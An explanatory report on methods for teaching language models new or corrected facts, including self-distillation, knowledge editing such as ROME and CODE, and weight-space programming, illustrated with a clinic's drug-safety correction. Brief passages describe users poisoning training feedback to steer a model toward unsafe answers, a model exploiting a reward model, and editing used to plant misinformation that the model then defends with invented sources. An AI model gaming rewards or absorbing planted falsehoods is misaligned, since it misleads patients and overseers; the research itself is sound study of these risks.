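Learning new facts can make a model worse at old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by fine-tuning PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on short factual questions and varying the share whose answers it didn't know. They counted a fact as unknown if the model got it wrong in all 170 attempts, and they measured hallucination by wrong answers to questions outside the training set.

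The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on other questions fell in a nearly straight line:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u.

Here k and u are the numbers of familiar and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the set is familiar and half unknown, a model scores about 40.6% when it has learned only the familiar half and about 36.4% when it has learned both halves. In the worst case, the researchers trained only on unknown facts until the model had learned them all. It then got 55.8% right on questions of the kind that the original model had always answered correctly. Stopping early would have left it at 95.6%.

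Gekhman and colleagues recommended stopping early or removing the unknown examples. Neither helps the clinic, because the guideline is itself the unknown example. Their results are more useful for the fact about ageing kidneys, which the assistant gets right in some wordings and wrong in others. Training on such facts gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% from training on facts the model already knew firmly.

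Two years later, researchers found a way to add new facts at a much lower cost to the old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using 8,000 familiar and 8,000 unknown facts. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on familiar facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points. To prevent the fall, the researchers first trained on the familiar facts for one pass and froze a copy of the model. They then trained on everything, with a penalty for drifting away from the copy's predictions:

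total loss = ordinary loss + λ × KL(frozen copy ‖ current model).

| Training method | New facts learned (%) | Accuracy on old facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Fine-tuning with the penalty | Within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning | 91 |
| Changing only the attention layers | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without any new facts | – | 95.8 |

Kaplan and colleagues call the penalty method self-distillation, though the frozen copy has no extra information in its prompt. The penalty preserves the model's existing knowledge but doesn't itself add new knowledge.

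Training only the attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, taught the model how to answer the questions but almost none of the new facts. The clinic could use this approach in its dispute about length, where it wants to change the assistant's style without changing its medical knowledge. Low-rank adaptation could not replace the penalty, because it left accuracy on old facts close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

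The damage depends heavily on which new facts the model learns. In a separate test, the model learned the countries of invented places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were named with random codes. Learning a million facts lowered the model's score on real places by 39 percentage points when the names were realistic, and by at most 4 when they were codes. With 10,000 facts, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like real ones.

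Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified account of memory. The model represents each name as a list of numbers, k. Teaching it a fact about name j changes its answer about name h in proportion to the overlap kⱼ · kₕ. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore shifts its answer about Milan slightly towards Greece, while learning the same about a random code hardly changes that answer.

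The experiments covered places, but drugs with related names may well overlap in the same way. A single correction about A and B would probably do little harm, but after a few thousand, the clinic's assistant could start giving wrong answers about similar drugs that nobody had corrected. Developers can also edit one fact in the weights directly, with an account of what caused the change, instead of training on many examples.

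### How self-distillation works

Fine-tuning on question-answer pairs makes a model imitate answers that someone else wrote. Self-distillation uses the fact that a model can often answer correctly when the explanation is in its prompt, and trains it to answer that way without the explanation. One model plays two parts. The "student" sees only the question x, and the "teacher" sees the question and the explanation c. Training repeats four steps:

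1. The student writes an answer, y.
2. The teacher reads the same answer from left to right. At each position it gives a probability for every possible next token, but it doesn't write an answer of its own.
3. A program compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's at each position.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, which stay fixed during the adjustment.

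If π(· | …) stands for the model's probabilities for the next token, the loss is

L = Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, c, y₍<t₎)),

where y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t. The loss is zero when the explanation no longer makes any difference to the model's predictions.

Each token in the answer also has its own score, called its advantage:

Aₜ = ln [π(yₜ | x, c, y₍<t₎) / π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)].

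Training reinforces a token if the explanation made it more likely (a positive advantage) and suppresses it if the explanation made it less likely (a negative advantage). Suppose someone asks the clinic's assistant whether a 70-year-old patient can take A and B together. The table shows invented probabilities for the first token of the assistant's answer.

| First token | Without the explanation | With the explanation | Advantage |
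|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.70 | 0.10 | ln(0.10/0.70) = −1.95 |
| "No" | 0.25 | 0.85 | ln(0.85/0.25) = 1.22 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The loss at this position is the negative of the average advantage, weighted by the student's probabilities: 0.70 × 1.95 − 0.25 × 1.22 ≈ 1.06. Training lowers the loss by moving probability from "Yes" to "No". Later in the answer, a token that the explanation doesn't affect, such as the name of a drug, has an advantage near zero. A reward for the whole answer gives every token the same score, whether or not the explanation affects it.

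The method is limited by the teacher's accuracy. Even with the guideline in its prompt, the clinic's assistant followed the old leaflet in 13 of 32 answers, so a student that matched this teacher perfectly would still tell some 70-year-old patients that the combination was safe.

New facts are also hard to train in because the student may never produce the necessary words. Suppose the student gives the word "guideline" a probability of one in a million at some position, while the teacher gives it 0.5. The loss above weights each token by the student's probability, so it pushes the word's score up with a strength of only about 0.00001. Swapping the two distributions inside the KL divergence weights each token by the teacher's probability instead, which raises the strength to 0.5. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) derives its method from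 the student-weighted version but reports that the teacher-weighted version worked best in practice.

### Teaching a model about the disasters of 2025

Shenfeld and colleagues published a method called Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning in January 2026. The prompt for the teacher contains an expert's example answer or a passage of text, along with an instruction to respond in the teacher's own words.

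The researchers first checked whether a model with an example in its prompt was a good enough teacher. The task was to choose the right command, given a description of a software tool and a user's request. A model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% with a suitable example. The researchers read 50 of the teacher's explanations of its reasoning and found all of them valid, so it wasn't merely copying the example. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model's behaviour, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26 for a fine-tuned model.

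Their test of new facts is closer to what the clinic needs. They collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training had ended. The articles contained about 200,000 tokens, and the question-answer pairs they generated from them contained roughly five times as much text. Some test questions were directly about an article, and others were indirect, such as which countries had needed international humanitarian aid in 2025.

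| Method | Every detail right (%) | Something right and nothing false (%) | Indirect questions right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on question-answer pairs | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91 | 100 | 100 |

This is good evidence that self-distillation can put new facts into a model's weights. The 18-point lead on indirect questions is the most encouraging figure, because a patient's question will rarely match a training example. But nothing in the original model contradicted the articles, so the experiment didn't test whether self-distillation can replace something a model has already learned, which is what the clinic needs to do with its assistant.

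To measure forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the model's average score on six general tests before and after training it to answer chemistry questions, use tools or reason about medical cases. Self-distillation was the only method that improved the new skill without a significant loss on the general tests, while ordinary fine-tuning caused substantial losses. When one model learned the three skills in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier ones, but each new round of fine-tuning quickly weakened them. These results don't show what learning about the disasters did to the model's older facts.

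Self-distillation may also preserve a model's ability to reason before it answers. The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions with answers but no written reasoning. Fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by about 29%, while self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses by only 9%.

The method needs a model that is already good at using its prompt. With a 3-billion-weight model, it did worse than fine-tuning on the chemistry questions, but it beat fine-tuning by 4 points with 7 billion weights and by 7 points with 14 billion. It also took about four times as long to train, because the student has to write answers during training. Training on a fixed set of the teacher's answers avoided that delay but gave worse results.

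Some student models copied odd phrases from their teachers, such as beginning answers with "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text. Shenfeld and colleagues stopped this by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss, which they describe as a workaround.

A teacher that can see the answer will tend not to hedge, so the model it trains may learn to sound too certain. This habit may be harder to notice. Cui, Li and Li (2026), in *A Brief Overview*, mention a study in which self-distillation suppressed a model's expressions of uncertainty, which improved its results on the training topic but harmed them elsewhere. The clinic's assistant should sound sure about patients over 65 and much less sure about younger ones, for whom its only source is an old leaflet. Training examples about younger patients therefore need to state that doubt.

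### Learning from a user's next message

Users often correct a chatbot in their replies, for example by saying that the code doesn't run or that they asked for one word and got a paragraph. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's next message as the explanation in self-distillation. The model is given the original question again with that message in its prompt, then re-scores every token of its earlier answer.

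In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers in a full sentence, and the user complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so they get negative advantages. If the user changes the subject instead, for example by asking for 27 × 4, the advantages stay close to zero and the model learns almost nothing from the exchange.

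The researchers took 14,000 real conversations from a collection filtered for signs of feedback. These gave about 50,000 interactions, each containing the conversation so far, an answer and the user's next message. Older OpenAI models had written the answers, so the models in training learned from reactions to other models' mistakes. The table shows scores before and after training.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Following instructions (IFEval) | Hard maths and coding (Arena-Hard v2) | Creative writing (Arena-Hard v2) | Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) |
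|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

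Most of the changes are small gains, but on maths and coding Qwen3-4B lost 1.2 points, and Qwen3-8B lost 0.6 points when the conversations were unfiltered. The gains came from the users' reactions. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the conversations, its AlpacaEval score halved, from 37.9 to 18.9.

These results don't show that the models learned facts from users. The largest improvement on the knowledge test was 0.8 points, which better reasoning or closer attention to the question could explain. There is also reason to expect little factual learning, because training in these experiments adjusted the model according to the advantages of tokens already in the answer. If the pharmacist replied that a March 2026 guideline had withdrawn the combination, the "Yes" in the assistant's answer would get a large negative advantage. But training couldn't reinforce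 a mention of the guideline, because the answer didn't contain one.

### A change of mind and a conflict between users

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model could adapt to a single user. Another language model simulated a user who liked short, casual answers for beginners. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. In a second run, the user switched to wanting detailed, professional answers after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed what it had learned.

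Overwriting an old preference with a new one is right when someone has changed their mind, because the old preference no longer matters. But in the clinic, a doctor who wants two sentences and a patient who wants two paragraphs will both go on using the assistant. If they share one set of weights, every message from the doctor undoes part of what the patient taught it, and vice versa. The assistant would then favour whoever had written more, or more recently. The researchers taught one model three preferences in a row without losing the earlier ones, but they had chosen compatible preferences.

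Giving each user a separate set of added weights would settle the dispute about length but not the one about the drugs, because the right answer about the drugs is the same for every user.

Training on everyone's messages together brings back something like a vote. Suppose three reviewers' replies would each move the teacher's probability of "Yes" to 0.9, and two reviewers' replies would each move it to 0.1. If those targets stayed fixed, the average loss would be lowest when the assistant said "Yes" 61% of the time, close to the 60% of reviewers who favored "Yes". A persuasive reason would count for more than a bare objection, even if the reason were false, because it moves the teacher's probabilities further.

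Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that some users may deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour by repeatedly rewarding evasive or rule-breaking answers. The method can't distinguish this feedback from honest feedback. They suggest adding principles for interpreting feedback to the teacher's prompt, but didn't test this. The clinic would be safer if patients' messages could influence only the style of the answers, and if medical corrections had to pass a source check before anyone trained the model on them.

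### When training treats every comment as correct

Honest feedback can also make training fail. *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard self-distillation treats the feedback as infallible, even though a teacher given that feedback may still be wrong. In the paper's tests, standard self-distillation sometimes led to very large, erratic weight changes, after which the models' answers abruptly became shorter.

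Their method, FIRE, uses a program that checks whether each answer is right. The model learns directly from its correct answers. For wrong answers, FIRE uses the feedback but limits how far a single token can push the model. At normal training speed, the limit is √(1 − Σp²), where p is the student's probability for each possible token. In the "Yes" and "No" example, the limit is 0.67, so FIRE would weaken ordinary self-distillation's push of 0.85. On three sets of maths problems, a small model averaged 67.0% with FIRE and 60.7% with ordinary self-distillation.

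FIRE decides what to weaken by splitting the feedback into parts and measuring how much the push changes when each part is removed. When the push is over the limit, the most influential parts lose the most weight. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an influential comment isn't necessarily harmful. The March 2026 guideline might be the most influential part of the pharmacist's explanation because it settles the question, so FIRE could weaken what the assistant needs to learn. The clinic also has no program that can check medical answers.

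### Feedback that improves a skill

Much of the evidence for training on written feedback comes from tasks where a model has to improve a skill but doesn't need new facts. The usual baseline is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which learns only from whether answers are right or wrong. GRPO has the model write several answers to one question and scores each answer. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all eight are wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

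*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* compares GRPO with two methods that use written critiques. In both, the model answers, receives a critique from a much larger language model and answers again. One method, a form of self-distillation, trains the model to give its improved second answer on the first attempt. The other trains the model to predict the critique. The table gives the results for first attempts, made without a critique.

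| Task | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars (% right) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest path through a grid (% right) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (% right) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 maths competition (% right) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Story writing (score out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

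The gains were very large on puzzles and modest on maths. Self-distillation did worse when the researchers replaced each critique with a statement of whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered.

The self-distillation method compares each second answer with the average of the first answers. If one of four first answers was right and all four second answers were, each second answer gets an advantage of 0.75. If second answers were compared with their own average instead, learning would stop whenever the critiques were good enough to make every second answer right, because no answer would be better than average.

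The form of a critique also affects what a model learns from it. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model on 282 maths problems. One version of the teacher received a complete reference solution. Another received a critique that followed the student's solution step by step, repeating the correct steps word for word and replacing the first wrong one.

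| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy of the most common answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72 | 26.67 |
| Reference solution | 30.56 | 43.33 |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.83 | 56.67 |

Training with the critique gave an average accuracy 16.11 percentage points higher than GRPO. It also did better than training with the reference solution, and the advantages of individual tokens suggest why. The reference solution was worded differently from the student's answer, so even the student's correct steps got negative advantages. With the critique, the negative advantages were concentrated where the student had gone wrong.

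Small changes in the critique could spoil this. When the critique quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the teacher tended to copy the mistake, and the wrong tokens got positive advantages. The correct tokens got negative advantages when the critique only declared the steps correct without repeating them. For the clinic, this suggests asking the pharmacist to replace the false sentence in the assistant's answer and keep what is right, rather than write a new answer.

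The 16-point lead is uncertain because the test had only 30 problems, with 12 attempts at each, and the researchers used those same problems to pick each method's best checkpoint. By the end of training, the lead over GRPO was about 8 points. The critic was also a much larger model that could see the reference solution.

Human experts can't critique every answer a model produces in training. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, use a limited amount of expert feedback to train a reward model, which then scores the other answers. As training goes on, the language model finds answers that the reward model overrates, so the researchers get the expert's comments on recent answers and update the reward model. They trained one model to write short stories and another to plan AI safety experiments, with a stronger language model standing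 in for the human expert.

They measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved, where 100% is the result of having the expert score every answer.

| How the reward model used the feedback | Stories: improvement achieved | Stories: saving in expert evaluations | Plans: improvement achieved | Plans: saving in expert evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In its prompt | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer | About 35% | 30 times fewer |
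| Fine-tuning, less feedback | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, more feedback | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | Smaller saving |

For the experiment plans, putting feedback in the prompt was no better than using an uncorrected reward model, which achieved 39%. The expert's comments were important. When a reward model was trained only on the expert's numerical scores, the language model began to exploit it in less than 200 training steps. A reward model trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. But even the fine-tuning run that needed the fewest expert evaluations started with 3,000 and added 1,500 in each round, far more than one pharmacist could provide.

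These three studies show that written feedback can teach a model to reason, write and plan better. None of them tested whether a model could later recall a fact it first saw in a critique. The clinic could teach the rule itself with question-answer pairs, or with self-distillation in which the teacher's prompt contains the guideline. Feedback on the assistant's answers could then improve how it explains the risk to a worried patient. Whether the assistant retains the rule through later corrections needs to be tested separately.

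## Changing a single fact and stating why it changed

The clinic wants its assistant to stop telling patients over 65 that drugs A and B are safe together. Training on many examples can do this, but it may also alter the assistant's answers about similar drugs. Knowledge editing is meant to avoid that by changing one fact in a model's weights and leaving the rest as it was. Most editing methods insert the new answer without a reason. CODE, a method published in May 2026, also trains the model on an explanation of why the answer changed.

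### Where a model keeps a fact

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer combines attention with a feed-forward part, which works on each word separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts that supply facts, using a method called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record its internal numbers at every word and layer.
2. Run it again with noise added to the words "Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answers "Paris".
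3. Repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring the recorded numbers in a different place. The places where this brings back "Paris" matter most to the answer.

The results pointed to the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name. But the location is not precise. The online article *But is it really in Rome?* reports that tracing locates a fact across several consecutive layers. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the sentence was worded.

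### ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Meng and colleagues' editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one table of weights, W, in a feed-forward part as a memory. A list of numbers called a key, k, goes in, and a value, Wk, comes out. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes the steps:

1. Take the key that the subject's name produces, kₑ.
2. Search for a value, vₑ, that would make the model give the new answer.
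3. Add a table Δ to W so that the key kₑ now produces vₑ.

Benz and colleagues give the formula for Δ:

Δ = (vₑ − Wkₑ)(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ).

The first bracket is the change required for the new fact. C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and multiplying by C⁻¹ makes the edit smaller in the directions most common among those keys. Δ has rank one because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the trace left by this regular pattern to identify the edited layer.

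Any other fact with key k receives a share of the same change, equal to (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ). Suppose each key has only two numbers and the new fact's key is (1, 1). Ordinary text uses the first number heavily, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. C⁻¹kₑ is then (0.25, 1), and the denominator is 1.25. A fact with the key (1, 0) receives 0.25/1.25 = 20% of the change, and one with the key (0, 1) receives 80%. Without C, each would receive 50%.

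MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference is that ROME forces the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT accepts a compromise. It minimises

λ Σ‖Δk‖² + Σ‖(W + Δ)kₑ − vₑ‖²,

where the first sum covers keys from ordinary text and the second covers the new facts. A larger λ gives more protection to old knowledge. For one fact in one layer, the solution is ROME's formula with λ added to the denominator.

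*AlphaEdit* (2024) restricts the edit to directions that the protected keys don't use, known as their null space. If Δk = 0 for a protected key k, then (W + Δ)k = Wk, so the layer's output for that key doesn't change. The table continues the example, with λ = 0.25 for MEMIT. It assumes that AlphaEdit protects the first direction and treats the second as unused.

| Method | New fact, key (1, 1) | Common fact, key (1, 0) | Rare fact, key (0, 1) |
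|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one update without C | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| ROME | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| MEMIT | 83% | 17% | 67% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 0% | 100% |

AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the keys it protects. In this example, the rare fact changes completely, so a clinic would want the protected sample to include keys for its less common drugs.

These methods clearly improved on simple fine-tuning. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, fine-tuning taught GPT-J every new statement but made nearly 90% of its answers about neighbouring subjects wrong. ROME was better at changing the target fact without changing answers about its neighbours. The statements came from CounterFact, a dataset in which the new answer is always false, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes.

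A model may process an edited fact differently from one it learned in training. Benz and colleagues edited GPT2-XL to give Germany as Elon Musk's birthplace. Before the edit, words linked to South Africa first appeared among the model's ten most likely words at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was already the most likely word at layer 24. This is a single example, but it suggests that the edit built a shortcut instead of updating the existing memory.

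A single edit can also severely damage a model. When Benz and colleagues used ROME to change China's location to Antarctica in a model, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose 50-fold. This happens because the formula's denominator can become tiny when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, which makes Δ enormous. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that repeated edits with either ROME or MEMIT also cause gradual damage.

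These methods store a fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, such as "A and B together", "are", "unsafe". That format has no separate field for the clinic's age limit, so an edit could easily make the model reject the combination for a patient of 40.

### Stating a fact and then denying it

In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, which introduces CODE, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a different failure, which they call self-refutation, in which an edited model states the new fact and then denies it. They edited a model to say that cricket was created in Australia. When asked about it, the model gave the new answer, then said that cricket had really been invented in England.

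They measured it with two kinds of question. A direct question asks for the fact. A harder one gives the old and new answers as options and has the model describe the subject before or after choosing, which brings up related things it learned in training. The clinic's patients could easily do the same by mentioning the old leaflet.

A language model judged the answers, counting one as self-refuting only if the edited model asserted the new fact, explicitly denied it and didn't return to it in its final answer. One such answer was enough to mark an edit as self-refuting. The rate excludes edits after which the model never stated the new fact when asked directly. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate with direct questions alone ranged from 4.1% to 29.3% across five editing methods. With both kinds of question, it was close to 30% for AlphaEdit and 47.3% for AdaLoRA, a form of fine-tuning.

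### The forced-answer test

Self-refutation can occur even without damage from editing a model's weights. Li and colleagues forced unedited models to begin their answers with "The answer is" and the new fact, then let them continue freely. Qwen-2.5-7B went on to deny the statement in 95.6% of cases. The rate fell to 6.6% when the prompt explained why the fact had changed.

Li and colleagues conclude that inserting isolated facts is inherently flawed. The test supports the narrower conclusion that a model can contradict a statement even when its weights are undamaged. Forcing a model's opening words doesn't change what it has stored, whereas an edit is meant to. The new facts were also mostly false. If someone forces a model to output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, most users would want it to correct this in the next sentence.

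### How CODE trains in the account

CODE (Causal On-policy Distillation for Editing) is a form of self-distillation. The teacher is the original model with the account, N, in its prompt, while the student sees only the question, q.

The first stage gives the student a starting point:

1. The teacher reads q and N and writes several possible chains of reasoning, z.
2. A program scores each chain by how likely it makes the new answer, o′, for the original model without the account: r(z) = (1/|o′|) Σⱼ log π_pre(o′ⱼ | q, z, o′₍<j₎). Here π_pre gives the original model's probabilities and |o′| is the number of tokens in the answer. With a one-token answer, a chain that gives it a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11, and one that gives it 0.3 scores −1.20.
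3. The student trains on the best chain followed by the answer, together written y, using the ordinary fine-tuning loss: L_sft = −Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | q, y₍<t₎).

In the second stage, the student writes its own answers, nine for each training example. At every position, training moves its probabilities towards those of the teacher, whose weights stay fixed:

L_int = Σₜ KL(π_T(· | q, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_θ(· | q, y₍<t₎)).

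Here π_T is the teacher, which is also given N, and π_θ is the student. This version of the KL divergence weights each token by the teacher's probability. Reversing the divergence made little difference, perhaps because the first stage had already made the new words likely.

Both stages were necessary. On questions that needed two steps of reasoning, Llama's accuracy was 67.0% with the full method, 12.0% without the first stage and 5.0% without the second. The self-refutation rate was 0.9% without the first stage, compared with 6.5% for the full method. A low rate doesn't prove that a method works, because it excludes edits that never produced the new fact.

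### Results by model and number of steps

The main test, MQuAKE-CF-v2, requires a model to combine an edited fact with others. After the cricket edit, for example, a two-step question might ask for the capital of the country where cricket was created. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on such questions, then the self-refutation rate, both in per cent. CaKE, an earlier method, trains on extra multi-step examples, so Li and colleagues compared it with a version of CODE that was also trained on them.

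| Model and steps | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | CODE | CaKE | CODE with extra examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2 | 10.3 / 24.2 | 14.0 / 29.4 | 67.0 / 6.5 | 69.3 / 14.3 | 79.3 / 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 | 9.0 / 25.9 | 13.5 / 30.6 | 59.0 / 11.9 | 61.0 / 15.0 | 68.5 / 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 | 3.5 / 40.8 | 5.0 / 37.9 | 61.0 / 8.6 | 72.5 / 13.9 | 78.0 / 5.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 2 | 31.3 / 29.4 | 31.3 / 30.8 | 75.3 / 5.8 | 87.8 / 28.6 | 77.3 / 2.2 |
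| Qwen-2.5-7B, 3 | 18.0 / 26.6 | 20.0 / 36.4 | 71.0 / 5.7 | 80.5 / 45.1 | 74.5 / 1.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 | 18.5 / 33.5 | 13.5 / 44.7 | 75.5 / 4.4 | 87.5 / 32.1 | 83.5 / 3.6 |

CODE cut self-refutation in every row of the results table and was far more accurate than MEMIT and AlphaEdit. With extra examples, it was more accurate than CaKE on Llama but not on Qwen. The accuracy figures also overstate how often a patient would get a correct answer, because a question counted as correct if the model answered any one of three wordings correctly, and a patient normally asks only once.

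On a second set, about real changes over time, CODE's self-refutation rate was 0.5% for both models. With Llama, CODE's accuracy was 85.3% on two-step questions and 70.5% on three-step questions, compared with 84.0% and 79.5% for AdaLoRA. Even before editing, the models answered 52% to 64% of these questions correctly, so they probably knew many of the facts already.

One edit took 569 seconds of training on a single consumer graphics card. In a batch of 90, each edit took 55 seconds. After those 90 edits, Qwen scored 71.67% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 71.95% before. With CaKE, its score dropped to 39.40%. Scores on mathematics rose slightly with CODE. These tests measure general ability and don't show whether facts about closely related subjects changed.

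### Does the cause matter, or just the extra text?

The researchers had a language model write the accounts as short news articles that presented the new answer as currently true, declared the old one obsolete and invented a plausible cause for the change. A second language model rejected any article that failed to do all three. The fall in self-refutation from 95.6% to 6.6% may therefore not be due only to the invented cause, because the articles also repeated the new fact and contradicted the old one, and any long text can change a model's answers.

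Li and colleagues also repeated the training with only the new fact, without the article. Self-refutation on two-step questions rose from 5.8% to 54.4% for Qwen and from 6.5% to 22.7% for Llama. The article therefore worked much better than the bare fact, but removing it also removed the repetition, the denial and the cause together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

There is better evidence that the models learned the content of the articles. When the researchers added "Why?" to a question, models that had learned the new fact gave the intended reason 66.0% to 86.5% of the time for invented changes and 91.3% to 98.8% for real ones. Meaningless extra text could not have taught them those reasons. But repeating a reason doesn't prove that the reason stopped the self-refutation.

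A proper test would compare three articles of equal length that all state the new fact and deny the old one. The first would add neutral background, the second a cause that doesn't explain the change, and the third the real cause. If all three reduced self-refutation equally, the causal account would be unnecessary for that purpose. The clinic might still want to include it, because patients ask why the fact changed.

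The results also don't show whether the new fact is true. After CODE training, a model defended the claim that cricket began in Australia by citing fictional colonial documents from the article, dated to the 1790s. The model no longer refuted itself, but it now presented a convincing falsehood. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to plant misinformation, so the source check has to come before training.

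For real changes, the CODE paper suggests using authentic documents as the account of why a fact changed, though its experiments used only synthetic ones. The clinic could use the March 2026 guideline and the report of the kidney trial. But it would have to change the part of CODE's recipe that declares the old answer obsolete, because that would be wrong for patients under 65, whom the guideline doesn't cover.

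### Language models that rewrite weights

In November 2026, several groups tested another way to change a model, called weight-space programming. A strong language model acts as the editor and changes a smaller model's weights directly in a programming session. The editor can run the smaller model a limited number of times, and it can test and revise its edits, but it may not use gradient-based training.

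*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) compares what an editor can do with different kinds of information on six simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital or adding 7 to a number. The edited model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had to respond correctly to a prompt containing only the input. Given 16 examples with answers, four editors produced models that averaged 88.5% to 93.0%, counting only finished runs. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples averaged 86.5% to 88.2%.

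One editor, Gemini 4 Argon, also worked without any answers. In different runs, it received a one-sentence statement of the task with 16 inputs, the same statement with all the inputs from the main test, or all the main-test inputs without the statement. The table gives accuracy on 30 items that the editor never saw.

| Task | 16 examples with answers (%) | Task stated, 16 inputs (%) | Task stated, all test inputs (%) | All test inputs, no statement (%) |
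|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 96.7 | 93.3 | 6.7 | 90.0 |
| Capitals | 96.7 | 93.3 | 16.7 | – |
| Past tense | 93.3 | 96.7 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| English to French | 83.3 | 66.7 | 0.0 | – |
| Doubling a number | 100.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 | – |
| Adding 7 | – | 100.0 | 100.0 | – |

Giving the editor a statement and 16 inputs worked nearly as well as giving it examples with answers, because it could supply the answers itself. It could not do this for a guideline published after its training ended.

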